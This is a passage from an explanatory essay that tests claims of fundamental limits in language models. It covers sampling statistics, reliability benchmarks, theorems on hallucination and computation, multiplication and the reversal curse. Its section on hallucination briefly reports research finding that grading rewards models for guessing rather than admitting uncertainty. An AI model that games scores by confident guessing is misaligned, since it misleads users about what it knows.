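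Reading the drafts can help show whether a model was guessing. Brown and colleagues read 105 drafts in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much better model than Pythia, reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%. On the problems that the model rarely solved, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 drafts, and three of the other four belonged to a problem with a wrong answer key. So that model was mostly not guessing, at least on easy material, but the check doesn't carry over to Pythia.

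The number of drafts a test should allow depends on how easily a guess can succeed. A formal proof of 100 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 100, is one of 10²⁰⁰ possible strings. Random typing would almost certainly never find it, so a success after 10,000 drafts would still be impressive. On a multiple-choice test, even three drafts are generous. A critic should therefore compare the model's score with that of a guesser given the same number of drafts.

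Another remedy is to require success on every attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what models can infer from images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. As a control, the strongest model received the questions without the pictures. It passed 6.6% of the 522 tasks on one try. These were mostly questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up details to support it. It passed only four tasks on all three attempts.

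### What a run of failures proves

If a model fails 300 times in a row on a problem, its true success rate could still be above zero. Testers usually set an upper limit on the rate by ruling out values that would make so many failures unlikely. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after n failures and no successes, a tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

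A model that gets 1% of its drafts right has a 99.996% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a thousand drafts. Three hundred failures in a row are therefore good evidence against a model that has to answer once, but almost no evidence against the same model when it can write a thousand drafts and use a proof checker to find a correct one. To conclude with the same confidence that all thousand drafts would fail at least half the time, a tester needs about 4,300 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, the test needs four or five times as many attempts as the number of drafts in the claim.

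Three hundred failures on one problem put an upper bound on a model's success rate on that problem. One failure on each of 300 problems bounds only the average success rate over problems of that kind, and the model could still solve one such problem in a thousand every time. Both bounds apply only to the prompt that the tester used.

The failures also have to be real. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger version of the model in Brown and colleagues' experiment, found the listed answer to every grade-school problem except one, for which the answer key was wrong. All 10,000 of its attempts at that problem counted as failures, which by the rule above would put its success rate below 0.03%.

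The Pythia models are a clearer case. They didn't solve a single competition programming problem in 10,000 drafts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. If so, the failure is real, but it comes from the training data rather than from a limit of language models in general.

### Does reinforcement learning add capabilities?

The number of drafts is also central to a dispute about how models learn to reason. Reinforcement learning makes a model's successful attempts more likely, so it needs some successes to start from and might only train the model to do more often what the original model could already do occasionally.

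Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning as they increased the number of drafts per problem. The trained models did much better with one draft, but the original models overtook them with hundreds. Suppose, for example, that the original model has a 5% chance of solving any problem in each draft, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one draft, the original model solves 5% of the problems on average and the trained model solves 54%. With a hundred drafts, they solve about 99% and 60%. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

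Researchers have disputed different parts of this. Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that a right answer among hundreds of drafts can come from bad reasoning. When they counted only drafts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead even with many drafts. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, thought that the training in such comparisons had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task, and reported successes on some tasks where the original model had failed in every draft. In September 2026, Laber and colleagues wrote that the contribution of this kind of training was still debated.

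Repeated drafts can't cleanly show whether training made success possible or only more likely. If the original model fails 1,000 times and the trained one succeeds, the original model's success rate may have been zero or one in 100,000. Telling these apart would take more drafts than is practical to generate.

Training that only makes correct steps more likely can still make a new task feasible. Because errors compound, raising a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises its success rate on a 200-step task from about one in 1.4 billion to 13%. The original model could already do every step, but no one could afford to generate enough drafts to expect a finished task from it. A disputed claim about what a model can do in one draft, or in a hundred, can be settled by checking whether the score changed, without deciding whether the training "really" added something.

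Yue and colleagues' finding still matters for how to test for a gap. When a trained model fails many times on a problem, its untrained version might still solve it, so a critic who claims that neither can needs to test both.

### One long chain or many short ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long chain of reasoning or for many short ones. Neither is better in every case.

Suppose a maze has 20 forks, each with one dead end and one way on, and a wrong turn becomes obvious after five steps. A short draft that guesses at every fork gets through about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts. A long draft can turn back at each dead end and try the other way, so it needs at most a few hundred steps. Adding one more fork doubles the number of short drafts needed but adds only a few steps to the long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri and colleagues (2025) proved that long drafts have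 this kind of exponential advantage on problems about finding connections in networks, and they also found it in experiments. This result fits the theorems on written steps, where the length of a chain determines what a model can work out.

Several short drafts do better than one long one when a problem needs little sequential work but the model easily makes a mistake at the start. The bicycle problem from 2022 was like this. Once a draft had subtracted the wrong number, it did not recover, and the fix that took the least computation was to start a new draft. A long chain of reasoning can also make an error and never correct it. Laber and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy fell, or rose and then fell, as the reasoning got longer, and they list the choice between long and parallel reasoning as an open question in the field.

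A gap claim with a budget of "100,000 tokens" is incomplete unless it also says how the tokens are divided among drafts. A model might fail the maze with a thousand drafts of 100 tokens each and pass it easily with one draft of 100,000. The critic should let the defender choose how to divide the tokens.

### "Never" and "not always"

So far a single success has been enough. Someone who wants to hand a task to a model and not look at the result needs a different measure, the chance that all of k drafts are right:

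pass^k = pᵏ.

The two measures diverge quickly as k grows. For a model that is right 90% of the time, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%. The same counting as before gives C(c, k) / C(n, k) as the estimate of pass^k from n drafts with c correct. With five correct drafts out of six, the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models at finding the root causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for the stronger model, Sol, than for the weaker one, Luna. But Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases on some attempts but not others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. Sol's advantage was mostly reliability, which a test of whether a model ever succeeds would not measure.

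*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google released in November 2026, is the largest test of this distinction on easy questions. It has 544 prompts that people find simple. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and has to list the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, and that the models had no web search or code.

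A model passes a family under "family pass^4" only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. "Family pass@4" is more lenient and requires only a success within four attempts. The top five of the 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five reached 100% on family pass@4. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The drop was far steeper among the other models, whose lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%.

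So the leading models can do these tasks, but not reliably enough to be left alone with them. Still, 85.8% is much higher than we would expect from the single-attempt scores. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single attempts right. If every answer carried the same independent risk of error, it would complete 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families. It completed 92.4%. The same calculation predicts rates from 52% to 72% for the top five models, and all five did better than predicted.

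The errors must therefore cluster. At the opposite extreme, all of Astra's errors might fall on 12 prompts that it always got wrong. It would then fail at most 12 of the 136 families and score at least 91%, which is close to the score it got. The actual pattern was less extreme, since Astra did not fail completely on any family, but its errors were evidently concentrated in a handful of them.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with such one-try scores can still fail most tasks that have many steps. That is correct if the errors are independent. If they cluster on certain kinds of step, a long task without those steps will nearly always succeed, while even a short task that includes one will often fail. Knowing which steps those are would then be much more useful to a user than knowing the average score.

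Several drafts can make up for some unreliability, though the exam doesn't allow them. If a model is right on 80% of attempts at a question, it gets four attempts in a row right 41% of the time. If each answer is a majority vote over nine drafts, that rises to at least 92%. Voting doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. So a "not always" gap in a model with one draft may disappear with nine.

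The scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty to models. They kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. In May and June 2026 they also asked five models each candidate question four times, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that models get wrong 3% of the time would still have an almost even chance of passing this test. But the test excluded questions that models had stopped getting wrong, so a random sample of simple questions would have given higher scores.

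The comparison with people is incomplete too. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions, which is lower than the best models' one-try scores, because people lose concentration and misread things. If errors at that rate were independent, a person would get all 16 answers right in only 21% of the families, although human errors surely cluster as well. To claim that people are more reliable than models here, a critic would have to test people on the same 16 answers.

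### Questions about pictures

Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. According to Rojas, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% came from miscounting objects. This is partly because more than half of the prompts include an image, but wrong answers were still about twice as common per prompt with an image as without. More reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual errors than with errors involving text and symbols, as one would expect if the model had lost the relevant detail before it started reasoning.

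More drafts also leave a large gap. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, and counted a question as solved if any of three drafts was right. The best model, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6% overall and 27.5% of the counting questions, where no other model did better. This scoring is nearly equivalent to having a perfect checker choose among the drafts, so a vote would presumably do worse. Three failures on one question prove little, since a model that is right on half its attempts will fail three times in a row on one question in eight. Failing three times on more than a third of the questions is stronger evidence of a gap. But Su and colleagues also removed the questions that models found easy, so the percentages apply only to questions selected to be hard for models.

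*Humanity's Sixth Sense* is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because human reviewers decided which tasks to keep. People passed 93.1% of them, and GPT-6-astra passed 53.6% at its maximum reasoning setting. Keeping only tasks on which all the reviewers agreed raises the human score somewhat, but hardly by 40 points. Tools for manipulating the images narrowed the gap but did not close it. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of more than 8,500 failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture doesn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic.

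Different models also tend to fail in the same way. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, such as misjudging the size of an object, so a vote among several companies' models would often return the shared mistake. This makes visual judgement a better candidate for a real gap than any text-only failure that a few more drafts can fix.

This candidate for a fundamental gap has narrowed from one model to the next, though. At the same maximum setting, GPT-6-sol passed 31.2% of the tasks and its successor GPT-6.1-sol passed 46.6%. Nobody can tell from such scores whether more training on pictures would close the rest of the gap, and Su and colleagues say that finding out would take a training experiment.

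## Proofs that language models must fail

Failures alone can't prove an inability, but a theorem could, and several papers since 2024 have offered such theorems. A theorem also seems to be the most precise kind of gap claim, because it requires definitions of the system, the task and what counts as failure. But a correct theorem may still have little bearing on the models people use. The tasks in the proof might never come up in practice, or every computer and every person might fail at them too.

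### A wrong answer for every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that nobody can rid language models of hallucinations, the usual name for plausible but false statements. Truth in the real world is hard to define, so they replace it with a function f that gives one correct answer f(s) to every possible question s. A model trains on more and more examples of f. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of this training, it is still wrong about some question. Their main theorem is:

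for every computable model h, there is a computable f such that h, at every stage of its training, gets infinitely many questions wrong.

"Computable" means that a program can work out the answer in a finite number of steps. The theorem therefore covers every language model, whatever its design, training data or prompt. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century:

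1. Make a table with one row for each version of the model: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on.
2. Give the table one column for each possible question, and fill in every version's answers.
3. Let f's answer to question 1 be anything except what version 1 answered, its answer to question 2 anything except what version 2 answered, and so on down the diagonal. Every version is now wrong at least once.
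4. To get infinitely many errors, choose an answer to question 100 that differs from those of all the first 100 versions, and do the same for every other question.

A program can run each version and then pick a different answer, so f is computable.

The proof fixes the model first and then defines a truth, f, that contradicts it. If version 1 answers "What is 2 + 2?" with 4, then f's answer is 5 or anything else except 4. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any model is wrong about the actual world.

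The proof also assumes only that language models are computable, so it applies equally to a pocket calculator or a chess program. It applies to people too if a program could in principle reproduce their answers, as many cognitive scientists assume. Someone who thinks people are exempt from the limit needs a separate argument.

Xu and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't apply to models that use external knowledge or tools, because these models learn about f from something other than training examples. This is right for a database that contains f's answers. But a calculator is a program, so a model with a calculator is still a computable system, and the same proof produces an f that the combination gets wrong.

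Under the strict definition, a model can't avoid error by answering "I don't know", since anything other than f(s) counts as wrong. Xu and colleagues also consider a more lenient rule that lets a model refuse any number of questions. Under this rule, a model can avoid hallucinating by refusing every question, but if it answers even one from outside its training data, they can construct a world in which that answer is false.

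Refusing to answer works much better in the actual world. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks up the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does sums such as 3 + 8 with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates. The diagonal argument can make it fail only by assuming a world where some sum has a different answer.

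Xu and colleagues also prove a positive result about any collection of functions that a program can list one after another, such as all functions computable in polynomial time. Some learner gets every function in the collection completely right after a finite number of examples. It can do so by going down the list and using the first function that fits all the examples so far. So the limit is on learning all computable functions with one system, which a user rarely needs.

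Their experiment is weaker support for the theory than it seems. They asked five models to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b, a task whose answer doubles in size with each extra letter. They told the models to answer directly and not to write a script. A GPT-4 version from April 2024 listed all 64 strings of six letters but failed at seven letters, where there are 128. With the letters a, b and c, however, it listed all 243 strings of five letters, a longer answer than the one it had failed to give. It then failed at the same task with x, y and z. The two alphabets require the same number of steps, so a limit on computation can't explain the difference.

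### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it explains any practical problem. They look at the probability of a hallucination,

P(h(S) is not an acceptable answer to S),

where S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask. This probability can be tiny even if the model gets infinitely many questions wrong. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. There are infinitely many possible questions of more than 20 words, but together they make up only about one in a million of those asked. A model could get every one of them wrong and still be right 99.9999% of the time.

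A worst-case theorem is about whether any failure exists. Users are usually better served by a typical-case result, which describes how often failures happen on the questions that come up. The worst case matters when an adversary chooses the questions or when a single error would be a disaster.

Suzuki and colleagues then prove that some learner can make the probability of a hallucination as low as anyone likes. The proof holds for any set of acceptable answers, even one that no program could compute, but the training examples must all be correct and come from the same distribution as the later questions. The learner memorises the examples and returns an empty answer to every other question. With enough examples, the training data will include almost every question that is short enough to be common.

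But for an alphabet of 27 symbols and questions of up to 20 characters, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They acknowledge that the number can be huge, and they use the memorising learner only as a tool for the proof. The result therefore gives no reason to expect real models to stop hallucinating. It does show that the diagonal argument can't explain a high error rate, so anyone who observes one has to look for the cause in the data or the training.

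### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues' argument is about typical questions, so it is more relevant to models in use. It concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict a large body of text. They argue that such a model will produce some false statements even if every statement in that text is true.

They connect writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. A language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Let err be the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_test the share of the test it gets wrong. Then

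err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake in the test separately. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and so will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a true statement, it generates that statement too rarely. A calibrated model still gives the rejected statements as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true ones can contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, so the rest must go to false statements.

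Some facts are impossible to recognise because they follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Suppose that a share sr of the N training statements give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. With probability at least 99%, the error rate on questions from the same distribution is then

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

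The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people mentioned only once, about 20% of later questions will be about people the model has never read about. It can only guess their birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

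For a perfectly calibrated model and sr = 20%, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 7.7% with a million training statements and 18% with a hundred million. Someone could observe these rates, unlike the infinitely distant errors of the diagonal argument. The bound doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. A person who had read the same text wouldn't know the missing birthdays either, but could say that they didn't know.

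The definition of a hallucination can also differ between theorems. Two of the paper's authors, Kalai and Vempala, published an earlier version of the argument in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in that version is anything the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it writes a sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the sentence is true.

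Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because the argument depends on calibration. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could predict the training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. A model that says "I don't know" instead of guessing has a large δ, so the bound allows it to make no errors.

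They argue that finished models still hallucinate because grading rewards guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. Search can supply a missing birthday, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

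### A fixed amount of computation

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from the cost of running a model. Their theorem is that if a prompt of N tokens contains a computational task of complexity O(n³) or higher, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". The argument has three steps:

1. Attention compares every token with every other token, so processing the prompt takes roughly N² × d operations, where d is the number of values that represent each token. This amount doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Llama-3.2-3B uses about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt.
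2. The time-hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, guarantees that some problems need more time than any given limit allows.
3. A model therefore can't correctly carry out a task that needs more than N² × d operations.

But N² × d is the amount of computation in one forward pass, and a model runs one for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough written steps, a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ or n¹⁰ operations.

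Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, but they call this an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis for later. They argue first that each basic operation of a reasoning model still has the same complexity. That is true but irrelevant, because the model performs the operation many more times. They also argue that many tasks would need far more reasoning tokens than a model is allowed to write. This is correct for sufficiently large tasks, but it makes the theorem depend on an unspecified maximum number of tokens.

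Even for one forward pass, some of the paper's examples don't work. One is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. The matrices contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens. N² is then at least 4n⁴, which is already more than n³. Another example is counting the strings of length k that can be made from n tokens. The paper treats this as being as hard as listing the strings, but the answer is nᵏ. For two letters and a length of ten, it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

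If we ignore constant factors, the limit also applies only when n is greater than d, because n³ must exceed N² × d and n is less than N. For Qwen-2.5-7B, d is 3,584, so the limit applies only to tasks where n is larger than that.

With tools, a system can exceed the limit on the network's own computation. If a model writes a program and the harness runs it, the program can take as many steps as the user is willing to pay for. Sikka and Sikka mention such composite systems as a way to reduce the problem, and grant that several models together can achieve more than one model alone. This is hard to reconcile with including agents in the theorem, because an agent normally calls a model many times.

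They also claim that agents can't, in general, check each other's work on hard tasks. Their example is a delivery route through 20 cities. They stipulate that the checker may use no shortcuts, so it has to compare about 10¹⁷ routes to confirm that one is the shortest. But a textbook method from the 1960s, which stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities, needs only about 400 million steps. Many claims are easier still to check. To confirm that a route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, a checker only has to add up 20 distances. Some checks do become infeasible as the problem grows, but for people and every known kind of computer alike.

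### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) draw the broadest conclusion. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the time required grows too quickly with the size of the problem for any computer to solve large cases.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Ingenia has to find a program A, below a certain length, that satisfies

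P(A(s) ∈ B_s) ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the size of the situation's description. If one in ten behaviours is human-like in some situation, random choice succeeds 10% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. Ingenia is also allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time. The conditions are deliberately generous, because if the task is hard for Ingenia, it should be at least as hard for a real engineer.

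The proof shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable:

1. Someone receives samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. Either a short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which.
2. Give the samples to Ingenia's method, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as human behaviour.
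3. If the method returns a program that beats chance, a good short program exists. If it keeps failing, none does.
4. A fast method would therefore solve the original problem quickly, which is impossible if standard conjectures about computation are true.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system of the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. The labels in that step can come from almost any process that a computer can sample quickly, whereas human behaviour is highly structured. A record of human chess games, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. A method could learn well from human data and still fail on the arbitrary labels, so its existence would not solve the hard problem.

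The same proof would rule out things that computers already do. Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the mathematics stays the same. Neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is darker or lighter than medium grey.

Real learners also start with a bias towards certain patterns. Convolutional networks, the kind that first did well on ImageNet, have a structure that suits natural images. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule one out. Children also learn a lot of their behaviour from other people, so anyone defending a theorem that covered every learner with that kind of data would need to explain how children manage.

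One could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms by hand, including cryptographic ones whose results look random. Some human behaviour might then be as hard to learn as the arbitrary labels. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such work, and that the problem may become much easier if the data include what they write down. A defender of the proof could exclude the written steps, but would then have to explain why learning without them matters.

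Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable. Once the data can be arbitrary, the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It also doesn't give a size at which learning becomes infeasible, so an engineer with a finite budget can't use it to make a forecast.

### Limits in the news

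News reports in 2026 announced further mathematical limits on AI. One, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, relies on old results. It says a computer would take 77 years to find a courier's best route through 20 cities, which assumes the computer tries every order at about a billion per second. At the same speed, the textbook method would take less than a second. The article itself notes that delivery companies plan routes for thousands of trucks with approximate methods that come within a few percent of the best. It also cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a program that can decide, for every piece of code, whether it will always behave as intended. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is correct.

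Antipov (2026), in *У ИИ действительно нет пределов?*, describes a different argument from a *Nature Communications* paper. It concerns programs that learn from observations to predict systems that change over time, such as ocean currents. The researchers constructed systems in which two different mechanisms produce nearly identical data but later lead to opposite outcomes. In the extreme cases, no amount of data makes the predictions more accurate than a coin toss.

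A simplified example is two lamps that both shine white for a thousand days, after which one turns red and the other green. Watching them for 999 days gives no evidence of which will turn red, so more computation wouldn't help, and a person couldn't tell them apart either. Opening the lamps might help, because that provides a different kind of evidence. The researchers suggest that a similar instability might partly explain why long chatbot answers drift from the facts, but Antipov stresses that they haven't proved this.

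### Comparing the theorems

A theorem's implications for a model in use depend on whether the theorem covers typical questions or only the worst case, which tasks and computing budget it assumes, and whether people or other systems have the same limit.

| Argument | Typical or worst case | Tasks | Budget | Who else has the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Worst case, with a truth built to contradict the model | For each model, at least one computable function | Any finite computation | Every program, and people if a program could reproduce their answers |
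| Kalai and colleagues | Typical questions, drawn like the training data | Facts without a pattern, especially those seen once | Any computation, but no source beyond the training data | Anyone who guesses as often as a calibrated base model |
| Sikka and Sikka | Worst case | Some tasks that need more than N² × d operations | One forward pass | Anything restricted to that many operations |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Worst case, with arbitrary data | At least some data that a short program could predict | Polynomial time for learning | Every learner that has to cope with arbitrary data |
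| The paper Antipov describes | Worst case, with systems built to mislead | Some systems that change over time | Unlimited data of one kind | Anyone with the same observations |

None of these arguments identifies a task that people can do and language models can't. The birthday theorem comes closest to showing a practical gap because it gives an error rate for ordinary questions, but it applies to base models, and most people use models with further training. A critic could test those models by choosing people whose birthdays each appear in a single obituary, asking a released model for the dates without letting it search, and counting wrong dates separately from refusals.

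## Four claims put to the test: multiplication, reversed facts, puzzles and random choice

Experimenters have been better than theorists at finding ordinary tasks that language models get wrong. Four such findings from 2023 to 2026 led to claims about what these models lack. Later experiments show how much of each claim holds when models are given more room to write, more attempts, different training or a tool.

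### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on tasks that combine many small steps. GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples included written working. They concluded that the models match parts of a calculation to parts seen in training, without learning a general procedure.

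Marcus (2023) argued in *Math is hard* that language models "still don't truly understand multiplication", however much data developers train them on. His evidence was MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85% of five-digit products right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew, whereas a pocket calculator scores 100% at every size. Marcus inferred that MathGLM does well on problems similar to its examples but never learns the multiplication algorithm. He thought a hybrid of a language model and conventional software might work, so his claim doesn't cover a model with a calculator.

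Researchers can test whether training produces accurate multiplication, though not whether a model "truly understands" it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) changed the kind of training instead of the amount. The researchers taught GPT-2 Small, a model less than a tenth the size of MathGLM, to write out its working, then removed the written steps a few at a time as training continued. The final model answered products of two nine-digit numbers directly and got up to 99% of them right, while ordinary training on questions and answers didn't get past four digits. So the earlier failure to answer directly was largely a result of how the training presented the task. General-purpose models aren't usually trained this way, and small ones such as Gemma-4-E2B still get most three-digit products wrong when they have to answer directly.

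Models that write out their working also make mistakes on long calculations. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain these without assuming that a procedure is missing. In a long row of similar tokens, such as digits, the network's attention falls slightly on the wrong ones. These small errors add up, and once the total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and two numbers that they fit to the data: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When there are two such directions, it simplifies to

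accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r × c²)).

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If each step had the same independent chance of error, a model with 63% accuracy at length 100 would have about 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli's curve therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster, which looks on a graph like a sudden failure at a certain size even though the noise rate is constant.

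They tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the model had to repeatedly multiply a running number by a small number and add another. The 2023 papers suggested that transformers couldn't do this kind of chained calculation. The formula fitted the results of this task well, but it failed completely on one of the other problems. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic, which is close to what Dziri and colleagues had suspected. Still, a model can evidently combine steps if it is nearly always right up to some length and gradually less reliable beyond it.

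A model with a calculator only has to copy two numbers correctly. The claim that holds up is that, without one, a general-purpose model gets large products wrong if it has to answer at once, and becomes less reliable as the numbers grow if it writes out its working.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund and colleagues (2023) claim in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". They trained GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When a fact had always appeared with the name first, the models could complete it in that order but not in reverse. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave Hawthorne's name no higher probability than a random name, and larger models did no better.

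GPT-4 had similar trouble with facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because the web contains far more text about Tom Cruise than about his mother.

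The same models answered correctly when the fact was in the prompt. If a prompt says that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* and then asks who the composer was, the network can find the answer in that sentence, whichever half of it the question mentions. A logical failure would have shown up there too, so the result doesn't fit the paper's first description of it as "a basic failure of logical deduction".

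The problem arises when a model has to recall a fact from training. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" makes her name more probable after his, but does nothing to make his name more probable after hers. People have a milder form of this problem. Most of us can easily recite the alphabet forwards but have to work out which letter comes before Q.

That also suggests how written steps can help. A model that can't go from the mother to the son can list actors, recall each one's mother and stop when the name matches. If it can list 300 actors and needs 20 tokens for each, a full search takes 6,000 tokens. Generating several drafts can also work, because the model can check each guess by answering the question in the direction it learned. Neither method works when there is no manageable list of candidates. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2*, trained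 models on invented biographies and tested whether they could identify a person from the details. The success rate was virtually zero whatever the prompt.

Changing the training data works better. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with the word order reversed, keeping each name intact. These models did much better on reversed questions. Since the network design was the same, the reversal curse isn't a limit of transformers in general.

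GPT-4's scores are from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. The question about Tom Cruise's mother is now useless as a test because so many articles about the reversal curse give the answer in both directions. A fair test would train a current model on new invented facts, each in one order only. It is still true that a model trained on a fact in only one order often can't recall it in the other, unless the fact is in the prompt or the model can find it by searching through candidates.

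### Blocks with disguised names

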